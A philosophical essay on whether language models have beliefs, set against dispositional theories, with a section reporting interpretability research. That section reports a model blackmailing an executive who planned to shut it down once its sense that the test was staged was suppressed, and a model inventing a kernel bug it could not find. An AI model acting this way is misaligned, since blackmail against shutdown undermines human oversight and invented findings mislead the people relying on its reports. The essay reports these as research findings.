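# Which dispositions count toward belief when a system's behavior is mostly text

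## What it means to treat belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalism about belief is the theory that a person believes something when she is prone to act, reason and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Philosophers developed the theory for humans, whose actions, reasoning and feelings mostly go together. Large language models are a harder case. They state facts and produce what look like inferences from those facts, but they may have no feelings, and some only produce text. Anyone who applies the theory to them has to decide which of a believer's tendencies count toward belief, and how heavily.

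A stock example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. A woman who believes this will usually say so if asked. She will look in the fridge when she wants a beer, and she will be ready to offer one to a thirsty guest. She will conclude that the fridge is not empty and that there is beer in the house. She will sometimes think silently that there is beer in the fridge, and she will feel surprised if she opens the door and finds only milk. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) builds a theory of belief on much the same list.

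Each entry on the list is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass tends to break when struck, and salt tends to dissolve in water. Schwitzgebel gives the general form as a conditional: if condition C holds, object O will enter state S, or is likely to. The arrival of C is the trigger, and O's entering S is the manifestation. An object can have a disposition for years without manifesting it. Salt in a sealed jar is still soluble, and the woman still believes there is beer in the fridge while she is asleep or doing her taxes.

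In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) distinguishes the capacity to do something from the tendency to do it. A husband may be able to talk through the tensions in his marriage but never do so. The distinction matters for language models because a model can output nearly any sentence under some prompt. Its ability to output "there is beer in the fridge" is therefore very weak evidence of anything. A tendency to output the sentence across a wide range of ordinary prompts where it would be appropriate could count toward belief.

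Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. He compares it with the stereotype of a tiger, which includes stripes and four legs. A white tiger or a three-legged one is still a tiger, though not a stereotypical one. Nobody could write out the stereotype of a belief in full, because there is no end to what a believer would do in different circumstances. People can also know what belongs in the stereotype without having considered the belief before. Few people have wondered whether Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, yet most could say how someone who believed it would react if Ed offered to lend it to them. People differ a little about what belongs in each stereotype, but they agree well enough about the central dispositions.

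The entries fall into three classes. Behavioral dispositions are tendencies to do something that others could observe, whether verbal (telling a guest about the beer) or nonverbal (walking to the fridge). Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, such as a new belief or an intention. They include inferential dispositions, which are tendencies to infer what follows from a belief and to revise the belief on contrary evidence. These will matter a good deal for language models. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised at an empty shelf. Some entries fit more than one class. The disposition to search the fridge anxiously for the last bottle involves both observable action and feeling, and Schwitzgebel allows that it may not divide into separate parts.

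### Partial matches and excuses

On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe something is just to match the stereotype for that belief to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. He thinks of personality traits in the same way. A hot-tempered man gets angry at small provocations, cools slowly after a quarrel and shows frustration as soon as someone thwarts him, and having the trait is just having those tendencies. In a more recent paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that although something in an extravert's brain explains why she behaves and feels as she does, any being with exactly the same tendencies would be exactly as extraverted, however different its insides. If beliefs are like this, a machine's lack of a brain does not by itself show that it has no beliefs.

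No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Even a sincere feeling of assent to the words "there is beer in the fridge" does not establish that a person believes it, because people sometimes feel assent to sentences they do not understand, and sometimes they deceive themselves. Whether a person has the belief depends on how many of the relevant dispositions they have and how central those dispositions are. So no single assertion by a language model could establish whether it believes what it asserts.

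Every disposition in the stereotype also holds only other things being equal. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and does not mention it when a thirsty guest arrives. His silence does not count against the belief, nor would it if speaking would set off a bomb or if he had fainted. These are excusing conditions, which explain why a disposition does not show itself even though the belief is still there. If Joe instead understands the guest's question, means to answer truthfully, and says there is no beer, nothing excuses his answer, and the natural conclusion is that he does not realize the beer is there.

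The two lapses differ in what we should expect Joe to do next. Once the guest has gone, a stingy Joe will take a beer from the fridge, while a Joe who sincerely denied having any will probably go to the shop. Schwitzgebel considers a rule that ascribers should excuse any deviation confined to a narrow range of circumstances. He decides that the rule only restates what "other things being equal" already meant, and he leaves the sorting to practiced judgment. That is reasonable for people, since everyone has a lifetime of practice with them, but nobody has comparable practice with machines. Schwitzgebel also offered the 2002 account as a description of when one may properly attribute beliefs to human beings, so applying it to a language model extends it.

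Sometimes a person matches an important part of a stereotype but departs from another important part, with no excuse. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing. In one of his examples, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend and defends her son to her husband, yet she feels fear and suspicion when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in a certain mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes. In another example, Ellen, who took four years of high-school Spanish, readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when it refers to a man.

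Neither woman is merely unsure. Someone who was 60 percent confident would tend to hedge wherever the subject came up, whereas Geraldine is quite confident of one thing in some settings and of the opposite in others. Schwitzgebel advises describing the mix of dispositions and stopping there, because a complete description leaves no further fact about what she really believes. Whether to use the word "believes" then depends on the purpose. It is fair to say that Ellen believes the rule when predicting which side she would take in a debate about Spanish nouns, but misleading when predicting how many embarrassing errors she will make in Madrid.

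### Narrow and wide dispositionalism

Dispositionalists disagree about whether the dispositions that make up belief include phenomenal ones, which are dispositions to have certain experiences. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call theories that include only behavioral and cognitive dispositions narrow dispositionalism, and theories that also include phenomenal ones wide dispositionalism.

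Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus both defended narrow versions. For Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Walking to the fridge satisfies a desire for beer only if there is beer in the fridge, so when a woman who wants beer believes there is some in the fridge, her readiness to walk there is part of that belief. Narrow dispositionalists usually define belief and desire together because someone who disliked beer could have the same belief and not go to the fridge.

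Schwitzgebel calls his broad theory of belief phenomenal or liberal dispositionalism. He cautiously traces it to Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 described what it is to believe that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. Ryle's skater tells herself and others that the ice is thin and draws conclusions from it, but she also skates warily, shudders and pictures accidents. Schwitzgebel reads the passage as appealing to behavior, thought and feeling together, and he counts Ryle as an ally, though not a steady one. Most readers take Ryle for a behaviorist who wanted to reduce all talk about the mind to talk about behavior.

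The choice between the two versions rarely matters for humans, because people who speak and act as believers do nearly always feel as believers do. It matters for a system that behaves and draws inferences as a believer would but has no experience. A narrow dispositionalist could count that system as a full believer. Schwitzgebel would count it as an in-between case at best because, in his view, people who ascribe beliefs care about inner life as well as conduct. He has also coined the term belief*, however, for the state such a system could be in without any experience.

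Representationalists identify a belief with an inner state that has the right content and plays the right causal role in a person's thinking. Dispositionalists, both narrow and wide, accept that such a state may explain the pattern of dispositions, but they identify the belief with the pattern itself. Schwitzgebel (2023) draws a similar contrast in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*. Representationalism is probably the dominant view in recent academic philosophy, as he acknowledged in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022). His main objection is that it forces a yes-or-no answer, because a person either has the relevant representation or does not. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that representationalists can handle mixed cases well. On their account, someone who is slowly forgetting an old friend's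 name still has the name stored but has trouble retrieving it, and a man who feels sure of God in church but doubts him in the seminar room has two conflicting beliefs, each active in its own setting. This reply shows that representationalists can say something useful about mixed cases, but it doesn't settle which theory is right, since a dispositionalist can accept every detail about storage and access as an account of what produces the pattern. To find out what a language model believes, a representationalist has to examine states inside the network, while a dispositionalist asks what the system would do.

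### Three kinds of system

"Language model" covers systems with quite different dispositions, and it helps to separate three of them.

A bare model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate routine picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Developers train the network on enormous collections of human writing, and the result will continue writing of almost any kind. The likely continuation describes a globe if the text so far is the opening of an encyclopedia entry on the Earth, and a disc if it is the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet.

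Developers turn a bare model into a chat assistant by training it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, until it responds to questions in a fairly consistent voice. A pure chat assistant only produces text for a person to read, so it affects the world only through what that person then does.

A language agent is a language model inside a program that gives it memory, plans and tools, so that its output has effects outside the conversation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to inhabit a simulated world called Smallville. The program records what each agent observes as English sentences in a "memory stream". The language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as events unfold. One agent, which started with the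 goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that for such an agent, the best candidate for believing something is having a sentence to that effect in the memory stream. The line between assistants and agents has since become less clear, because many chat products now search the web, run code and keep notes between conversations.

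Suppose each system has received the information that there is beer in the fridge. The table compares the three systems with the stereotype of that belief. "Present" means only that a system reliably shows the outward behavior. It leaves open whether the system's output counts as saying something in the full sense.

| Disposition | Bare model | Chat assistant | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm that there is beer in the fridge when someone asks (verbal) | Disputed | Present | Present |
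| Conclude that there is beer in the house, and change course on learning that the fridge is empty (inferential) | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Bring about a change outside the conversation, such as taking beer off a grocery order (nonverbal) | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Walk to the fridge and take one out (nonverbal, bodily) | Absent | Absent | Absent, unless the program controls a robot |
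| Feel surprise at finding no beer (phenomenal) | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The bare model's verbal disposition is in doubt because its output depends heavily on the kind of document it is continuing. It will affirm that there is beer in the fridge in one story and deny it in the next, and it is hard to say which answer, if either, is the model's own.

All three systems are marked "disputed" for inference. They often output what follows from a statement, and Schwitzgebel credits language models with excellent stability and good use of inferential connections for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The dispute is over what produces these outputs and how far the ability extends. *Are language models rational?* (2024) cautions that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. *Beliefs and Behavior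 in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model's various outputs are predictable from a single underlying belief state, but leaves open what would justify the word "belief". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident about language agents, whose programs feed stored sentences back into the model's planning. But the model inside the agent still does the inferring, so doubts about the model also apply to the agent.

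Opinion leans more heavily against AI systems feeling surprise than "disputed" suggests. Schwitzgebel reports that scientists and the public strongly favor the view that no AI system is yet meaningfully conscious, though he expects that consensus to break.

A woman with total paralysis would show the same gaps as a chat assistant in both nonverbal rows. Nobody would conclude that she had stopped believing there was beer in the fridge, because the paralysis excuses the missing behavior and she still thinks and feels as a believer does. A chat assistant never had a body, and whether it feels anything is disputed. This leaves open whether the gaps in its profile count against belief, whether they can be excused, or whether some of those dispositions were never part of belief.

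## The view that conscious experience and feeling are part of belief

Schwitzgebel's wide dispositionalism makes conscious experience part of belief, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that he has given a good reason for this. The disagreement matters for language models because researchers can observe a model's outputs but have no agreed way to tell whether it has experiences.

### Same behavior, different experience

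Schwitzgebel argues for this most fully in his paper on superficialism, the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on surface facts about them, not on deeper ones such as the wiring of their brain. He counts conscious experience as a surface fact, whereas a behaviorist counts only outward behavior. His running example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of a pair, and think a little less of the taste of a friend who wears them.

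He begins with an alien whose inner workings differ from ours as much as possible. It sees an internet advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror and exclaims something in its own language. It would never buy a pair except as a joke. He suggests that most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He then imagines a being built as much like us as possible that has none of these tendencies. It doesn't avoid dungarees or agree with friends who call them hideous, and it has no excuse, such as rehearsing the part of a character who likes them. This being does not believe that they are hideous, however similar to us it is inside, because in both cases belief depends on dispositions.

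Behavior and experience go together in those two cases. Schwitzgebel next holds the outward behavior fixed and varies the experience:

- A being with no experience at all, which philosophers call a zombie, says and does everything that someone who found dungarees hideous would. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree about whether it has beliefs.
- A woman says and does the same things, but she feels inner delight whenever she sees a pair. Here he thinks that the inclination to ascribe the belief would be seriously weakened.
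- Another woman feels neither delight nor loathing. When she sees dungarees, she experiences only the sound of a trumpet. He expects the same reluctance here as in the case of delight.

He also considers people who have the experiences without the behavior. If something like paralysis excuses the missing behavior, the person still counts as believing the claim. If someone feels passionately confident of a claim but has no inclination to assert it or act on it, and nothing explains why, he expects people to disagree or to withdraw the ascription of belief. He concludes that ordinary judgments about belief follow behavior, experience and inference together, and that they become unstable when someone has some of these without the others.

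Schwitzgebel does not explain at length why having the wrong experience should count against belief more than having none. A simple explanation in the case of delight is that the delighted woman matches part of the stereotype for the opposite belief, that plaid dungarees are lovely, while nothing about a zombie suggests that belief. Her profile is mixed, like Geraldine's, and a friend who learned about the delight might suspect that she was only pretending to disapprove in public.

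The trumpet is harder to account for, because hearing a trumpet isn't part of believing that dungarees are lovely. If we only count matches, the trumpet-hearer and the zombie do equally well, since both have all the outward dispositions and neither has any of the expected experiences. Perhaps her case seems worse because dungarees mean nothing to her, so her words and actions seem disconnected from her point of view, whereas a zombie has no point of view. But this explanation is awkward for Schwitzgebel because it suggests that experience matters mainly when it clashes with the rest of the profile. A narrow dispositionalist could accept that while denying that every believer must have experiences. The explanation would also have the odd consequence that a language model would become a worse candidate for belief if it acquired experiences that had nothing to do with what it was discussing.

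The choice of example matters too. To find something hideous is largely to react to it with distaste, so a being without distaste already lacks much of what "hideous" conveys. The belief that there is beer in the fridge involves much less feeling. In the reversed case, a man fetches beer whenever a guest asks, but he thinks to himself that there is none and is startled each time his hand closes on a bottle. It would be odd to say that he simply believes there is beer in the fridge. A man who fetched the beer with no thoughts about it would look much like anyone who does so while absorbed in conversation, although the absorbed man, unlike a zombie, would have the thoughts if something prompted them. So for ordinary factual beliefs, contrary experience still seems to count heavily against ascribing the belief, but it is less clear that absent experience does.

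### What people want to know when they ask what someone believes

Schwitzgebel accepts that a philosophical theory may depart from intuitions about cases for good practical or scientific reasons. His pragmatic argument is meant to show that practical reasons favor his view too. He says we care what other people believe because we care what they would do, feel and infer. For example, you might want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because her birthday is coming up, or because you wonder whether she is silently judging your new boyfriend, who wears them.

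Schwitzgebel first uses this to exclude inner architecture from what belief requires. Suppose we invent the word "schmelief" for the state of people whose dispositions match ours but whose minds have a different deep structure. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. We would want another word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. We would use that word for new acquaintances, whose inner structure we don't know, and for most purposes it would be more useful than either narrower word. He concludes that this broader state is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

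Schwitzgebel argues that conscious experience belongs in the concept of belief because people care about it in its own right. He lists feelings of confidence and doubt, conscious judgment, inner speech, imagination, surprise, and nervousness about what might happen, and he considers these too central to our interest in other people's beliefs to leave out of the stereotype. His example is someone who says one thing while inwardly thinking the opposite, though he adds that a pure case may be even harder to imagine coherently than a zombie. In his chapter *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, he makes a similar case for dispositionalism in general, arguing that it focuses on what we do and should care about when we ascribe beliefs.

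His verdict that nonconscious systems are at best in-between believers follows from this. If experience is among the main things people want to know about when they ask what someone believes, then phenomenal dispositions are an important part of the stereotype. A system with no experience lacks all of them, and nothing excuses the lack, because the system has no phenomenal dispositions for anything to block. It would therefore fall short of full belief even if it behaved flawlessly.

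A nonconscious system may lack not only the phenomenal dispositions but also, in the full sense, the cognitive ones. On Schwitzgebel's account, cognitive dispositions lead to states that are themselves patterns of behavioral, phenomenal and further cognitive dispositions. For example, someone who concludes that there is beer in the house because there is beer in the fridge gains a new belief, which includes its own dispositions to have experiences. A nonconscious system could draw this conclusion only in the reduced sense that his term belief* allows.

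Schwitzgebel is only loosely committed to this view. His main aim in the paper is to defend superficialism, and he says he has no strong objection to defending the behaviorist version on practical grounds, since people often care considerably more about behavior than about inner life. He also suggests that insisting on consciousness may soon look old-fashioned.

### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's objections

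In their criticism of Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that, to their knowledge, he offers no argument that wide dispositionalism explains more than a narrow version that includes cognitive dispositions. The familiar objections to dispositional theories are objections to defining mental states by behavior alone. They argue that a theory can meet these objections by adding cognitive dispositions, so they doubt that phenomenal dispositions are needed.

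The 2002 paper makes some use of phenomenal dispositions against those objections. Hilary Putnam had imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but show almost none of the usual signs of it. Schwitzgebel replies that such beings still have the phenomenal and cognitive dispositions that go with their mental states, and that if they lacked those dispositions, we would have no reason to attribute the states to them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the cognitive dispositions alone would be reason enough. A super-spartan who shows no sign of pain may still conclude that his leg is broken and decide to rest it.

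This answer doesn't extend to beings that could never act, such as Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note, Stalnaker identifies the states that figure in cognitive dispositions by their role in explaining behavior. A Weather Watcher's inferences would lead to other states defined by behavior, but none of those states would ever produce behavior. Experience would be the natural thing to appeal to instead. So Schwitzgebel had at least the beginnings of an argument in 2002, but it concerns beings very unlike a language model, which produces a great deal of behavior.

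The pragmatic argument in the later paper is a more direct answer and gives a reason for including experience, though it is less clear that the reason is good enough. Suppose Jordan has no experiences but acts and infers exactly as Trina does. We would again want a word for what the two have in common. We would use it for new acquaintances before we knew whether they were conscious, and it would serve for most purposes. The reasoning that excluded architecture from the concept of belief seems to exclude experience too. Schwitzgebel himself predicts that people will find the notion of belief* so useful that they will forget the asterisk and call it "belief".

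He can reply that people care about architecture only because it supports the dispositions they care about, whereas they care about experience for its own sake. That is true, but people also care a great deal about whether their friends' beliefs are true, and a belief doesn't have to be true to count as a belief. He could add that saying what someone believes is supposed to tell us about their inner life. If you hear that your friend finds your boyfriend's clothes hideous, you learn something about how she will feel at dinner. But you can learn this just because feelings usually accompany the rest of the profile in humans. Hearing that someone has been awake for two days also tells you how she feels, though "awake for two days" doesn't mean feeling tired. The pragmatic argument therefore gives a good reason to want some word that covers experience, but a weaker reason to think that word must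 be "belief".

Schwitzgebel may not mind this result, since he wrote in 2002 that he felt no urge to ask what belief really is, beyond asking which way of thinking about it is useful. If that is the right attitude, he and his critics could agree on every fact about a nonconscious system and disagree only about which use of the word "belief" would serve people better.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also point out that, with few exceptions, theories of belief have held that a belief need not be accompanied by any phenomenal state. They support a parallel claim about desire with an imagined agent whose Kantian moral desires move her to act from duty without pleasure. This doesn't quite answer Schwitzgebel, who agrees that a belief can exist without any accompanying experience, since a sleeping woman still believes there is beer in the fridge. He requires a disposition to have experiences, which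 she keeps while she sleeps. Similarly, the agent who acts from duty takes no pleasure in what she does, but nothing in the example suggests that she has no experiences. The objection needs a believer with no disposition to experience anything, and people disagree about exactly that case.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's alien argument addresses the view that full belief requires consciousness. If an advanced species made contact with us, they write, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether their minds had the right structure to produce consciousness. If full belief required consciousness, we could hardly be sure that the aliens had beliefs while doubting that they were conscious. Schwitzgebel's dungaree-hating alien is a different case, because he stipulates that it feels horror.

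Schwitzgebel could say that we would know only that the aliens have belief*, and that we call it "belief" because we tacitly assume that such sophisticated creatures are conscious. We could test this by imagining that we learned for certain that they are not. Some people would then stop calling it "belief" and others would not, which is the same disagreement that arises over the zombie. Another reply is that we can know a thing is present without knowing everything it consists of. People recognized water for thousands of years before anyone knew it contained hydrogen, and perhaps we could recognize alien belief without knowing about the experience it involves.

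That second reply is available to some wide dispositionalists but fits poorly with Schwitzgebel's own position. According to superficialism, belief depends on facts that are fairly easy to observe, and he recommends the view partly because it lets us ascribe beliefs without first investigating anyone's internal workings. The consciousness of an alien or a machine is not easy to observe. He expects that once some experts begin to regard AI systems as conscious, people will be unable to agree for a long time on whether they are, because every test will rest on assumptions that someone can reasonably reject. On his view, then, people may be unable to settle whether an AI system fully believes anything even when they know everything about its behavior. He half acknowledges this tension when he remarks that a theory centered on consciousness may be "not superficial enough".

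### Felt and functional emotion

Much of the discussion doesn't distinguish emotion from experience in general. Emotions involve feelings, but they also change what a person attends to, plans and expects, and a system might have those changes without the feelings. Ryle's skater, who believes that the ice is dangerously thin, can illustrate both the feelings and the changes.

| Emotion and occasion | Felt side | Functional side |
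|---|---|---|
| Dread, as she steps onto the ice | A shudder, a tight chest | She listens for cracks, keeps near the bank and plans a way off |
| Surprise, when a truck drives across safely | A jolt | She stops, looks again and revises her estimate of the thickness |
| Relief, on reaching the shore | A sense of release | She drops the escape plan and turns her attention to other things |

The dispositions on the functional side are behavioral and cognitive, so a narrow dispositionalist already counts them. Schwitzgebel clearly wants to count dispositions to have feelings as well. He specifies that the believer is disposed to feel surprise and disappointment on finding the beer gone, not just to show them.

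The three emotions differ in how closely they are tied to the belief. Dread and relief depend on what the skater wants as much as on what she believes. A stunt performer in a dry suit could believe just as firmly that the ice is thin and feel no dread. Many beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, seldom cause any such emotion. Schwitzgebel similarly argues that if a man feels no disappointment on learning that something he had counted on is false, we may find him strange, but we can't accuse him of bad reasoning. A person who feels unusually little emotion can still match most belief stereotypes well if she has the other experiences on Schwitzgebel's list, such as conscious judgment and inner speech.

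Surprise is more closely tied to belief because it needs no particular desire and varies with confidence. Schwitzgebel observes that someone with only modest confidence feels less surprise on being proved wrong. He also finds it hard, though perhaps not impossible, to imagine a man who fully believes there is beer in his fridge and feels no surprise when it is missing. This is some of the best support for treating a feeling as central to belief. But much of the example's force may come from the functional side of belief, since we naturally picture the unsurprised man glancing at the empty shelf and shutting the door as if nothing had changed. If he instead stops, checks the other shelves, asks who drank the beer and crosses it off his mental list of what is in the house, it becomes easier to accept that he believed it was there but felt no surprise.

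For most beliefs, then, the stereotype seems to require the functional side of emotion, and particular emotional feelings are marginal. Schwitzgebel's position does not depend on those feelings, because his argument is based on all the experience a nonconscious system would lack, including conscious judgment and inner speech.

The same disagreement arises about the emotions themselves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish pleasurable sensations from being pleased that something is so, as when someone is pleased that the store is open. They see little reason to deny that language agents could be pleased in the second way, even if the agents have no sensations. Relief that the ice has held might be a similar state. Someone who thinks relief has to be felt will say that the agent has only the functional part of relief.

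### Evidence from inside language models

Researchers can look for the functional side directly, because they can read and alter a network's internal activity while it runs. Earlier work had found internal representations of psychological states such as desperation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that a model can both put into words and reason with. They worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

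A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and at every layer it holds a long list of numbers called an activation. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words a given activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. They calculated how a small change in the activation at one layer alters the activation at the last layer, and averaged the answer over a thousand varied prompts:

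J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E is the average over positions and prompts. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging separates the model's general readiness to mention a concept from its use of that concept in any one sentence. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens and use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that it picks out.

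They first tested whether the J-space controls what a model reports. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the readout before the model answered. When they replaced the "soccer" pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". To test whether the J-space has more influence on reports than the rest of the model's representation, they split the representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside carried only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the part outside.

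The J-space also affects inferences. To complete "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and when Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept on 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active J-space patterns at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell close to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and judge grammaticality about as well as before.

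These results bear on the inferential row of the earlier table, which was marked as disputed. They show that at least some of a model's answers and inferences draw on the same internal state, which is not written in the conversation, much as a person's unspoken belief guides both what she says and what she concludes. They do not establish that the model contains beliefs. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens lists active concepts without showing how they are combined, and a belief that the dog bit the man involves the same concepts as a belief that the man bit the dog.

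Their findings on emotion-like states are suggestive but much more limited. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a history of choices between A and B, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. After "happy", words such as "repeat" were active in the model and it chose A again. After "sad", words such as "switch" were active and it chose B. Swapping these patterns between the two conditions reversed both choices. This looks like the functional side of satisfaction and disappointment, but the prompt supplied the emotion word, and the patterns the researchers swapped represented the strategies "repeat" and "switch". They did not identify a state of happiness or sadness and show that it changed the choice.

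Other examples come from reading the J-space without altering it. "Panic" appeared when Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and decided to invent one. The researchers describe this as an emotional reaction, but "panic" is also the standard term for a kernel crash, so the word is weak evidence of anything like fear. "Damn" appeared when a model had been told to suppress a thought and failed. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction, rather than the failure, might have caused it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a user who mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realize the danger. "WARNING" became active in the trained assistant while it was still reading the message, but in the bare model only after the reply had begun. This resembles the early shift of attention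 in human alarm, though it could equally be a plain judgment that the dose is dangerous.

The clearest evidence that a silent assessment changes a model's behavior can be explained by a judgment, without any feeling of suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in the J-space, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Something that functioned like the belief that the scenario was staged had been helping to prevent the blackmail.

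Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed J-space activity in part of the network while three models narrated their stream of consciousness. The text remained fluent but became flat and mechanical, with far less talk of sensation and feeling, while control disturbances of the same size left such talk near its usual level. The same thing happened when the models were asked to describe another person's experience, such as that of someone waiting by the phone for dreaded news. The J-space thus appears to support writing about experience in general, an ability novelists need even for characters who have never felt anything. The change in the models' self-descriptions therefore doesn't show that suppression switched off an inner life.

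Even much better evidence of this kind would leave the main question open, because access consciousness is distinct from phenomenal consciousness. A thought is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to have it. Anthropic claims that the J-space supports the functions of access consciousness, but says that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences. It also doubts that any experiment could settle the matter. Schwitzgebel's phenomenal dispositions require experience, so evidence of access consciousness strengthens the case for belief mainly on the narrow view.

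The research could also help on the wide view if access brings experience with it, which philosophers dispute. Its title refers to global workspace theory, on which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory's neuronal version, describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) several rounds of exchange with one of the researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their queries. One important difference from the brain is that signals in the brain's workspace cycle repeatedly through the same circuits, while the J-space develops over a single pass through the model's layers. Someone who thinks that broadcasting information is enough for experience, even without the cycling, could take the findings as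 evidence that a language model has some of the phenomenal dispositions. But a person could also accept every result and still deny that the model has conscious experience, on the grounds that only living things can be conscious.

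## The view that saying and inferring are enough

Philosophers whose accounts of belief leave out experience still have to decide which behavior counts. Schwitzgebel points out that behaviorists can disagree about this. A system that only produces text can never believe anything if belief requires bodily action in a shared world, but perhaps it can if tendencies to use language are enough.

Some beliefs make this view attractive. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is the belief that Confucius loved the ancient rituals of the early Zhou dynasty. Most people who believe this will never do anything about it except say it, write it or draw conclusions from it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a much more general claim. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes them as arguing directly from language models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion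 that the models have beliefs and desires.

A recording can repeat a sentence about Confucius without inferring anything from it, so saying things isn't enough without inference. The view therefore has to specify what a system must be disposed to say and infer, and Schwitzgebel's notion of belief* does this. He doesn't think belief* amounts to belief, but someone who does can adopt his conditions unchanged.

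### Belief* and its five conditions

Schwitzgebel first proposed the idea in November 2023, with GPT-4 in mind, and gave four conditions. His later paper on superficialism gives five. A language model believes* a claim P if:

- it consistently asserts P, or something close to it, when someone asks about P directly;
- it often brings up P when P is relevant to something else it is writing, for example as a reason for an answer;
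- it rarely denies P, professes ignorance about P or denies what plainly follows from P;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply a further claim Q, and Q matters to what it is writing, it commonly asserts Q or enters a state that makes it readier to assert Q later;
- all these tendencies are fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against P.

The later version corrects a slip by referring to claims that follow from P. In 2023 Schwitzgebel wrote that the model should rarely deny claims that imply P, but such a claim can be false for some other reason. For example, "Cobalt is a gas and sits two places to the right of manganese" implies that cobalt sits two places to the right of manganese, and any chemist would deny the whole claim because cobalt is a metal.

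The stability condition is also new, though Schwitzgebel was already interested in stability in 2023, when he suggested to GPT-4 that Nice was the capital of France. GPT-4 contradicted him, and it relied on Paris being the capital when it recommended destinations for a traveler who wanted to avoid the capital.

Words like "consistently" and "rarely" set no exact threshold. Schwitzgebel considers this a strength and recommends ascribing belief* whenever the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand.

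The fourth condition looks circular because it explains believing* one thing partly in terms of believing* others. The word "inference" raises the same worry, since we usually think of inference as moving from one belief to another. If a model must have beliefs before it can infer anything, we can't use its inferences to explain what its beliefs are.

Schwitzgebel's solution is Ramsification, a technique for defining a group of terms together. He takes it from a 1972 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. We first write down how the states in question relate to one another and to things that we can describe without mentioning belief. We then replace the name of each state with a variable. Let P be the claim that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, M the claim that manganese has atomic number 25, and Q the claim that cobalt has atomic number 27. A tiny part of the result would be:

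There are states s₁, s₂ and s₃ such that
- a system in s₁ tends to output P when someone asks about P;
- a system in s₂ tends to output M when someone asks about M;
- a system in both s₁ and s₂ tends to enter s₃ when Q becomes relevant;
- a system in s₃ tends to output Q when someone asks about Q.

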